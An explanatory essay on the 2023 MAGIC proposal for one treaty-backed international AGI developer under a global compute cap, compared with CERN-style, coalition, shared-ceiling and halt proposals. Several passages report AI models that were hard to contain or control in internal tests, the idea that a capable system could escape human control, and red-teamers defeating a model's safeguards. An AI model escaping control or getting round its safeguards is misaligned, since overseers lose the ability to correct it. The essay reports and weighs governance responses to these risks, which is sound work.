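# The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): the 2023 proposal for a single international developer of advanced AI

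## What the proposal says

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is a proposed international research body that would have a worldwide legal monopoly on developing advanced artificial intelligence. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* on 13 October 2023, less than three weeks before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit. A treaty would create the consortium, member states would jointly support it, and everyone outside it would have to keep the computing power used for their AI models below a fixed limit. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though the paper acknowledges that the term has no agreed definition.

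Current AI models begin as a huge collection of numbers that encode nothing useful. In a training run, developers feed data through the model, and specialised chips repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Engineers measure the computing power this uses, called "compute", by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, would need about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by twenty-four zeros) if they ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so a limit on compute can serve as a rough limit on capability.

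None of the three authors spoke for a government. Jason Hausenloy was an independent researcher, often based in Singapore, who had worked at that country's AI standards body and held a visiting fellowship at a UN research centre, according to his United Nations University staff profile, *Jason Hausenloy*. Claire Dennis had been a US diplomat and then a consultant in the UN Secretary-General's office, according to Oxford Martin School's *Claire Dennis*. Andrea Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that calls for prohibiting superintelligent AI, according to ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*.

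### Earlier calls for an international body

By the autumn of 2023, discussions of AI often drew comparisons with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and with CERN, the European laboratory where states pool their money for particle physics. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's leaders, proposed "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, with power to inspect systems, restrict their release and demand audits. It also suggested a joint project that major governments would set up and existing developers would join. In June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an IAEA for AI.

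Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) surveyed these ideas in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in September, five weeks before the MAGIC paper. They thought the nuclear comparison appealed to people because both technologies can do great good and great harm, and because advanced AI needs scarce chips that governments might track as they track uranium. They also suggested that developers who feared their own products kept building them because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and makes nobody safer. On this view, restraint works only if something binds all the companies at once.

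The single guarded site had a precedent in the work of Ian Hogarth, whose essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. By September he was chairing the British government's AI taskforce. Hausenloy and Dennis describe a thought experiment of his called "The Island", in which one highly secure facility builds advanced AI and all other development becomes illegal. The October paper, which cites the essay, has the same arrangement at its core and adds a cap on compute, a way to enforce it, a research plan and terms of membership.

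Hausenloy and colleagues base their case for a monopoly on timing. Many proposals of 2023 relied on testing a system once it existed. They argue that if a system can improve quickly during training, a test at the end comes too late, so overseers must be able to watch the run and abort it. They point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to build one first. From this they conclude that all advanced development has to move into one facility. They do not explain why it would be insufficient to have an inspectorate with constant access to training runs at several companies, which could also halt a run midway.

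### Exclusive: the monopoly and the cap

The first of MAGIC's four proposed features, exclusivity, depends on a compute cap with two thresholds. Only MAGIC could train models above the higher one, the moratorium threshold (the "Horizon Threshold"). Between that and a lower oversight threshold (the "Frontier Threshold"), other developers could train models under regulation. Below the lower threshold they could carry on as before, and the authors expect most AI work, such as medical imaging or fraud detection, to stay there.

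Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a companion report for the summit, recommend 10^24 FLOP as the first moratorium threshold and describe it as about the size of ChatGPT. Their support for the number is loose. They cite an extrapolation from 1998 that had computers matching the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, the high marks of OpenAI's model GPT-4 in professional exams, and forecasts of AGI within a few years by heads of AI companies. All of this is an argument for a low limit. None of it picks out 10^24 over a figure ten times higher or lower, and they leave the final choice to MAGIC. (They also write that a threshold set "too low" would let others build AGI, where they must mean too high.)

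Enforcement would begin with the cloud-computing companies, whose data centres almost all AI developers use. Each member state would order the providers in its territory to block any training run above the limit, and the states would verify one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service. They do not address the case of a company like Google, which would have to police itself because it both rents out data centres and trains its own models.

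A second layer of control would cover chips, which keep getting cheaper and more powerful, so more people will be able to assemble enough of them to train advanced AI. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase an H100 chip without anyone recording where it went. Member states would set up a directory of such chips and monitor the supply chain. They would also impose export controls on states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it, covering the chips, their designs and the machines that make them.

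The proposal targets compute because it is physical. A regulator can find a data centre far more easily than an idea or a dataset, and every type of AI model needs computing power. The authors concede that controlling compute may become less effective. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and if advanced models become small and cheap enough, a compute threshold may stop being workable. They therefore propose lowering the threshold over time, investing in safety research and adding a monitoring agency. The cap would keep tightening while it was in force, and each reduction would restrict developers who had been below the previous threshold.

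### Safety-focused: a research plan with a stopping rule

MAGIC's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible, with speed a lesser concern. The proposal describes this approach as "differential technological development", which means advancing safer technologies first and holding back dangerous ones. It criticizes current models as black boxes because nobody understands their internal computations, and some abilities were discovered only after millions of people had started using a model.

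Researchers would start from the largest models of the day, at about the level of GPT-4, and change their design to make them easier to interpret and to put known limits on what they can do. The first goal would be a provably safe model that matches existing ones. If the researchers succeeded, they could slowly extend the model's capabilities. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. The early products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and general-purpose systems would come later.

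The stopping rule depends on the word "provably", but the proposal does not describe what such a proof would contain. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil set a softer standard, "compelling affirmative evidence", and acknowledge that experts do not yet know how to show that a powerful system is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly write that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures, only a theoretical possibility that developers could build systems with clear boundaries. If applied strictly, the stopping rule could keep MAGIC at the first stage for a very long time.

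The paper concedes two further problems. Safer designs carry a "safety tax" because a system with less compute and no internet connection is less capable and harder to sell, so in an open market the unsafe one wins. The monopoly would remove that pressure, which is one reason the second feature needs the first. The other problem would arise if MAGIC found a way to get the same capability out of a smaller black box. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest black box available and get a much more powerful system. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them with any outside researcher, including those from member states.

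### Secure: isolation, vetting and a neutral site

The facility would be among the most heavily guarded on Earth. Its computers would use specialised encrypted hardware and have no connection to outside networks. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would pass background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and know only their own part of the work. Anyone who breached secrecy could go to prison, and a non-compete clause would bar those who left from joining a similar project. The site would have to be secure and both geographically and politically neutral.

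The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a project on this scale can keep secrets. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while the project was still running. A leak like this could matter more for MAGIC, because a thief can copy a trained model in full and needs no uranium to use it.

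The proposal concedes that greater security would mean slower science. Several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and researchers do not all need to live in the same place. The proposal's fallback is a network of fewer than ten linked laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which it concedes would give up some security and control.

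### Collective: many members, few insiders

The fourth feature concerns membership and the distribution of benefits. Powerful states such as the United States and China might champion the project with a first group of supporters, but they would have to commit early and credibly to admitting every other country. States with no chance in an AI race would get some influence over the direction of the technology and a share of the results. The first results would be scientific discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another member. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems that could automate much of the economy, members would need an equitable mechanism for dividing the profits, which the proposal does not specify further.

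Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that openness conflicts with secrecy. They propose that as many states as possible join the moratorium, but that only a small, carefully selected group of scientists see the advanced research. Selection would take into account expertise, conflicts of interest and security clearance, with international representation where possible. Hausenloy and colleagues believe that states would still join without access to the research, for the economic benefits and added safety. This would require considerable trust from governments, which would have given up their own programmes without access to the only remaining one.

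Two of the proposal's precedents bear on this point. Under the Montreal Protocol, nearly all states agreed to phase out a technology, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, but industry had a substitute for them. The other precedent is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which the proposal credits with giving developing countries access to medicines. TRIPS is an odd choice because it chiefly obliges members to protect patents, and poorer countries obtained cheap medicines largely through its exceptions.

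### What the companion texts add

*Taking control* proposes MAGIC alongside the compute cap and a rule for systems between the two thresholds. Under this rule, a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that its system was safe before building it. Miotti and Wasil contrast this with the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to publish, which in their view let work continue until a test shows danger.

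They also give MAGIC an emergency role that the original paper barely mentions. A shutdown system, or "kill switch", would be able to detect a dangerous development, alert the right officials, and halt a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Governments would rehearse it every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would contact OpenAI and have it take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

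Both texts start from national action. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would each impose a moratorium, and that these national bans would become the basis of a treaty. In Miotti and Wasil's timetable, a leading country would cap compute by executive order, build its own shutdown system and draft the treaty. A second summit, six months after the British one, would present the draft to other governments, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months. States that refused would face export controls and sanctions. No such treaty existed when the twelve months ended in November 2024.

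*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty with fourteen articles. It sets the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP and the oversight threshold, which it calls the "Danger Threshold", at 10^21 FLOP. One H100 chip would take about a month to reach the lower threshold, as FLOP are usually counted. However, the draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train large models at 16 bits or fewer, and the draft has no rule for converting between the two.

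The draft goes further than the MAGIC paper in some respects. The paper's moratorium covers training runs, while Article II of the draft also prohibits civilians and the military from deploying, transferring, possessing or using any system above the threshold. It makes no exception for existing models, so a country that ratified it would have had to withdraw products its citizens were using. The same article bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used to create them. States would report their large concentrations of AI chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute thresholds, which are expected to fall as methods improve.

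The draft treaty does not include MAGIC. Article VI only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards an international agency, which would verify compliance and research how to control powerful systems. Miotti does not exempt this agency from the cap. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely, whereas MAGIC would have standing permission to train AI above the limit that applies to everyone else.

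The proposed treaty would enter into force sixty days after a second state ratified it, even if neither state developed advanced AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of Miotti's models, needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. A party could withdraw from the proposed treaty on six months' notice by declaring that, in its own judgment, extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

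### What the paper leaves out

Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what legislation it would need. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario, compatible with other bodies such as an auditing agency or a scientific panel. Their paper does not explain in detail how member states would vote, what each would pay or who would lead the consortium. Miotti and Wasil leave "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" to judge whether a system is safe enough for the next stage of research, without saying what happens if the two disagree. The draft treaty has a yearly conference of states review the thresholds and would later make the agency responsible for adjusting them, but it contains no voting rule for either.

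Hausenloy and Dennis, two of the MAGIC paper's three authors, had already considered a laboratory with exclusive rights to advanced AI, enforced by a moratorium, in their September paper. They judged that it would likely fall short. It would need the consent of the leading companies and of the United States, where most of them are based, and companies competing for profit have little reason to build such systems together. They added that, without accompanying measures, frontier AI might be running on consumer hardware by the time the facility opened. The MAGIC paper, published in October, addresses that last worry with chip controls but doesn't explain why Washington or the companies would agree to the plan.

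## One exclusive developer or a shared laboratory like CERN

Several people in 2023 wanted an international AI laboratory. Unlike most of their ideas, MAGIC would require every other laboratory to stop developing advanced AI. The danger during training does not by itself justify this, because inspectors could watch and abort training runs at several companies. Hausenloy and colleagues' case for a single developer therefore rests mostly on their other reason, competition.

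A company that spends a year on safety work gives its rivals a year to catch up, and if they overtake it, it loses most of its say in what gets built. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes the same problem, though it takes no side on whether there should be one developer or many. A leading developer might need to pause at some critical level of capability while its safety team builds and tests more safeguards, and it has less time to do so if others are close behind. If it is four months ahead and finds a fault that will take twelve months to fix, it can either release the system with the fault or let a competitor that never looked for the fault finish eight months earlier.

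A joint laboratory with rivals outside it would have to keep up with companies that were still training models or accept that its safer designs would lag behind, even if its member governments told it to be careful. Bostrom points out that a "CERN for AGI" would not by itself eliminate competing companies or the incentive for powerful countries to run national projects. He also doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to have a commanding lead. A real monopoly would require all capable states to agree to give up their own projects and ban private ones. The MAGIC proposal includes a compute cap for this reason, and Miotti and Wasil expect the cap would let MAGIC's researchers work on controlling powerful systems without getting drawn into a race.

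The argument is right that a careful developer needs protection from less careful ones, but MAGIC's own members would also press it to hurry. Governments that had given up their own programmes for a share of its results would want those results soon. MAGIC would be racing again if it suspected that a state was secretly exceeding the cap.

### The comparison with CERN

Shortly before the November 2023 summit, Miotti presented MAGIC to TIME readers in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. He wrote that "CERN exists as a precedent for how we can succeed with MAGIC", and that MAGIC, like CERN, would take development out of the hands of private firms. This gets CERN's history wrong, because particle physics had no private industry to take over when European governments began to set up the laboratory in 1952. They wanted accelerators that most of them could not afford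 alone.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* limits the organisation to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and excludes work for military requirements. It also requires CERN's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available" (FCDO 1960, the British foreign ministry's copy of the treaty). MAGIC would differ from CERN on the following points.

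| | CERN | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research in particle physics, with no military work | Building advanced AI safely and sharing the benefits |
| Membership | Twelve European states at first, about two dozen now | Every state that accepts the cap |
| Secrecy | Must publish its results | Vets results before release; staff who leak secrets can go to prison |
| Legal status of rival work | Lawful | Illegal above the cap |
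| Source of exclusivity | The cost of its machines | A treaty that outlaws competitors |

CERN is selective about its member states but open with its science, so physicists from many non-member countries work there. Nearly every state could join MAGIC, but few scientists would have access to its work. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sees a "serious disanalogy" here. CERN, the international fusion reactor ITER and the International Space Station could include adversaries because their work had few military implications. Advanced AI has many, and spies would have a strong incentive to steal a model. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable. CERN itself ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

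The most important difference between MAGIC and CERN is exclusivity. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues write that CERN "retains exclusive access" to its facilities and that no single nation could replicate ITER because of its cost and complexity. Their reference for CERN is a news item about one of its experiments releasing data to the public. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is the only machine of its kind because it is so expensive, and any state is free to build a bigger one. The United States began digging an 87-kilometre ring in Texas, more than three times as long as CERN's, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993 as costs rose.

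Cost alone would not leave AI with a single developer. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run cost $10 million to $100 million and could cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Those prices would exclude universities and start-ups, but the largest technology companies and the richest states could still afford them.

Miotti compares the ban itself to government controls on uranium and on research that engineers lethal pathogens, which governments either prohibit or confine to laboratories with very high biosafety. These comparisons are closer to what he wants because they involve legal restrictions, but neither is a monopoly. Dozens of maximum-containment biological laboratories operate around the world, and many countries run nuclear programmes under international inspection, so both cases look more like licensing. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed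 in 1946, was much like MAGIC. It would have had an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

CERN is a good precedent for a more modest plan than MAGIC, in which states jointly fund and govern a large facility. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes this comparison because CERN, ITER and the space station all needed more capital than a university or even some countries could provide. A shared AI laboratory would not require a ban on other developers, and it could lend computing power to any large research project. It could also specialise in public goods such as clean energy, or in learning to control AI systems, and public funding would give it different incentives from a company's.

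CERN also has rules on matters that the MAGIC paper leaves open. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in its council. Under the CERN Convention, moving the headquarters out of Geneva would require the approval of two thirds of all member states.

### Leaving rivals free to build

The recent proposals most like CERN come from people who worry more about countries falling behind in AI than about the race itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power that cannot stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and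 the European Union 5 per cent. They think other countries must therefore either depend on foreign systems, whose owners could copy their data or cut off their access, or avoid those systems and become weaker.

Pooling resources would help because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster of chips used for it will cost more than $20 billion. Member states would share these costs and oversee the partnership, while appointed managers would be free to run a few core facilities. The founders would decide the remaining details, including whether to license the models or release them openly. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a similar plan for the EU, with one hub for researchers, up to five for computing,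 and room for private investors and like-minded countries.

The *Blueprint* would place no new restrictions on outsiders, so American and Chinese companies would carry on and the partnership would be one more developer trying to reach the frontier. Its supporters reply that it would have no shareholders to satisfy, and that a responsible project could attract scarce researchers and so push other developers to behave better. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who moved to California years ago, so it is less impressive than it looks. The partnership would also need American chips, at least at first, even though it was meant to end that kind of dependency.

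Bostrom would leave development with companies but open their ownership to the world. In his main example, one or more American corporations build AGI, and people and governments worldwide buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The US government regulates the company and can block unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise it or force foreign shareholders out. He prefers this to a new international body because company law already exists and investors trust it. His plan also needs little public money and could start immediately. A foreign leader with a stake in the company might have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

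He also defends the model as fairer than a national project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is one person owning everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and he gives no score for a project run by many governments, the relevant comparison here.

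Bostrom's model does not ban outsiders if it includes several companies, and he says this version resembles the current situation. If there were only one company, the US government could license it alone, restrict its competitors' access to chips and press other countries to ban similar projects. This would also be a monopoly, under American law. Bostrom admits that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts. The US government could stop the company from selling its best systems to China even if a Chinese investor owned part of it.

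### A monopoly for a coalition

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) accepts most of MAGIC's case for exclusivity but rejects a project led by the whole world. This tentative note comes from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium that built a global satellite network and gave member countries votes in proportion to their investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that are essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later.

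The project would contract the work to one or more companies. Members would ban unapproved training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC. Non-members that accepted the same limit and refrained from cyberattacks would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

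Forethought wants a monopoly for much the same reason as MAGIC's supporters. It would give the developer time, and even a pause of a few months at the right moment could be very valuable. Forethought chose a smaller group because a project led by the United Nations seemed less feasible and might get stuck in the Security Council. Feasibility also explains the voting rules. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Decisions such as whether to deploy a model would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the other countries could never outvote the United States. They would also have physical safeguards, as half the computing power would be outside the United States and every founder would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

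The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down later. MAGIC's stopping rule, by contrast, would slow development. Forethought accepts that its plan would bring AGI sooner but considers this worth it for control over the pace. The plan is risky because, if China stayed outside and kept training, the coalition would have sped up the technology without ending the race.

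Belfield suggests a US-led partnership of allies and companies that would become the exclusive developer more gradually, if at all. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries joined at one of three levels depending on how much they paid, and their level determined how much technology they received and when. The allies have bargaining power because the best chips come from Taiwan and depend on Dutch machines. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, later absorb the remaining Western projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Under a companion proposal, countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips.

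He ranks this plan against a private project and a national one on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and avoiding misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he does not include a global monopoly among the options. The F-35 programme also shows how much power the leading country keeps. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a partner that was making parts for the aircraft, because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system.

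Both plans rely on a lead over China to buy time for safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* describes the effect of centralisation on the race with China as unclear. Merging the Western projects would end the competition between them, but the combined project might move faster or slower than the separate ones, and China might speed up in response.

### One limit for several developers

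The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario "AI 2027", would deal with China first. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a plan it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan's central idea is a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence". Under the plan, superintelligence would arrive in about 2040, a decade later than the project otherwise expects.

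Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how it would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move existing chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but all stay below a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries become observers with little real vote, and follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and part of the wealth.

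A ceiling like this would answer the argument from competition without closing anyone down. If a company spent an extra year on safety, its rivals could pull ahead only as far as the ceiling. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, argues that the amount of safety work developers can take on, the "payable safety tax", is more important than the length of the delay. The MAGIC proposal responds to the same concern by removing the competitors that make this work hard to sustain, whereas Plan A would keep those competitors from benefiting by skipping it.

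The two plans also differ on secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote Plan A, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check their safety work. MAGIC would keep much of this secret in case someone used it to build a more powerful system. That worry applies to Plan A as well. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Published training methods would presumably help such a project.

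*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post on the plan, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the plan details how to make computing power visible and how to let each country destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses, but includes almost nothing on how the governments would decide which uses to permit. In a reply, the plan's side concedes that countries would have to "muddle through" case by case, but maintains that this would still be a significant improvement. The gap is serious because the whole plan depends on two rivals repeatedly agreeing on when to raise the ceiling. MAGIC has a similar gap because the proposal lacks a voting rule.

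The disagreement is over whether shared limits can stop a race or only a single developer can. Hausenloy and colleagues already accept shared limits for the regulated developers between their two thresholds. They think such limits fail for the most powerful systems, and they may be right, because inspection is harder there. If MAGIC has a monopoly, inspectors only have to find very large training runs outside it, since any such run is a violation. Under a shared ceiling, large runs are legal in many places, and inspectors have to judge whether each one will produce something too capable. Companies under a shared ceiling would also keep the staff and chips to race ahead if the deal broke down.

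But both systems fail if states can hide large training runs. If inspectors can reliably tell which runs are dangerous, several developers can work under one ceiling. The monopoly is therefore clearly better at stopping a race only when governments can find the large runs but cannot tell which of them are safe.

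## Whether any laboratory should be exempt from the cap

Some people who want a cap on compute object to MAGIC because it could exceed that cap. They want the cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and they doubt that an international body would know any better than OpenAI or the US military. A system capable enough to escape human control could escape from any of them, whatever their security.

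On this view, no threshold could justify the exemption. If governments set the limit so low that a model just above it would certainly be harmless, states would want to cross it for their own important projects and would have no safety reason to leave that to MAGIC. If governments set it high enough that a model above it might be dangerous, MAGIC should not cross it either. The objectors also think the exemption would be hard to justify to the public. People might accept a rule that nobody may break, even to cure cancer, if breaking it could kill everyone, but they would be less willing to accept being told that the technology is deadly and that somebody else will build it for them.

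This argument is strongest if danger begins at a particular number of FLOP. Danger probably rises more gradually, in which case a laboratory that goes slightly past the limit, offline and ready to abort, takes a smaller risk than several companies that rush far past it. A monopoly therefore helps if the danger comes mainly from haste. It helps much less if the danger comes from ignorance, because a patient developer who cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one may still build the unsafe one.

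States might accept a cap that exempts one laboratory. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and nearly every other state has joined it anyway. But those five already had the weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

### Whether MAGIC could prove a system safe

Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". They answer the objection with the staged research plan, under which MAGIC would go beyond existing models only after proving that its own models are safe. A laboratory that kept strictly to this plan would add few risks to those the world already faces.

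Existing models have changed a great deal since 2023, when the paper gave GPT-4 as its example. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. If MAGIC opened now and experimented with the largest current models, as the paper suggests, it would begin with systems like these. Isolation might not be enough to make that safe, as Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

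A proof of safety is still a long way off. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one route, proposed by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Researchers would use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to extract the algorithms the model has learned. They would then write safety requirements in a formal language and have a computer check that the algorithms meet them.

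In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to extract. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Even with a full explanation, somebody would have to define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check.

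MAGIC could settle for testing, but tests can miss problems. Finke describes a trial in which developers rewarded people for making a protected model produce harmful content. After 3,000 hours, no tester had beaten the safeguards on all ten test cases, though testers had often succeeded on some of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. Miotti and Wasil similarly criticise companies' safety policies because tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and nobody has a complete list. MAGIC's tests would have the same limitation.

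All this evidence comes from companies that compete with one another, and a slower laboratory might do better. An 18-month horizon makes sense for a team that expects much more powerful systems soon, but a monopoly could spend ten years on the full explanation. For now, though, MAGIC could not meet its own standard of proof. It would have to either accept weaker evidence or stay at the first stage, where it would have little use for an exemption.

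### A halt with no exempt developer

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligence, has drafted the most complete alternative. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, the limit suggested for MAGIC. They cite the MAGIC paper as an example of a joint project meant to avoid racing, and reject that approach because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

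Their agreement still allows some training above the limit, but it exempts particular activities rather than particular laboratories. A technical body could approve large training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else its director considers safe. Either the United States or China could veto any of these. The category of "other activities" is broad enough that the two governments could probably use it to permit a joint laboratory if both wanted one.

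The agreement would also forbid some of the work that MAGIC might do, such as building smaller black-box models with the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues would restrict any research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, because such research would let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, which inspectors might miss.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the halt would leave time for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Researchers could study new models below the limit, as well as the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025, which people could keep running but not substantially retrain. Supporters of MAGIC could object that researchers cannot learn to control a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build. Scher and colleagues consider using AI to solve alignment, but conclude that early systems may not be good enough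 and that more capable ones would be riskier to create. The disagreement depends on how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, and neither side has evidence that settles it.

A middle position is to give the joint laboratory its own, higher limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Bilge for a joint laboratory that could train above 10^23 FLOP. Nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. Another plan in the review, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, bases the upper limit on the level of risk and would keep it until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

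A second, higher limit on the exempt laboratory would at least bound the risk it could take. Bilge's upper limit is 250 times the lower one, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about five years, outsiders training just below the lower limit could build what the laboratory could build at its upper limit today. Governments would have to keep lowering both limits or also restrict research that reduces the compute needed.

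### How a halt might end

The MIRI agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues write that the conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. (Finke calls the project a necessary condition, which is stronger than their wording.) Both plans could therefore include an international laboratory. MAGIC would open first and then look for evidence of safety, while the MIRI agreement would probably require most of that evidence before a laboratory could open.

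The halt could end sooner if leaders fear that a covert project will build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

Finke looked for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. They have rules for withdrawal, but none specifies how to tell when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Finke then graded seven ways of deciding when to relax a compute limit. The criteria were how accurately each would track the real risk, how easily states could verify it, how much sovereignty it would preserve, and whether it had worked before.

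Creating a global AI project scored high on verification but only medium on accuracy, because it would give safety researchers better conditions but would not show that they had succeeded. It scored low on sovereignty and precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's resilience to AI scored high on accuracy, though Finke concedes that measuring it is an open problem.

Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If states could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This would favour states that wanted to resume development, and Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. Finke also recognises that companies expecting a time limit to expire could spend the years before then preparing to expand.

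The two plans differ most on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to respond if a country outside the agreement did the same. The MIRI agreement requires twelve months' notice and would make the departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A major power that had decided to leave seems unlikely to do this. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

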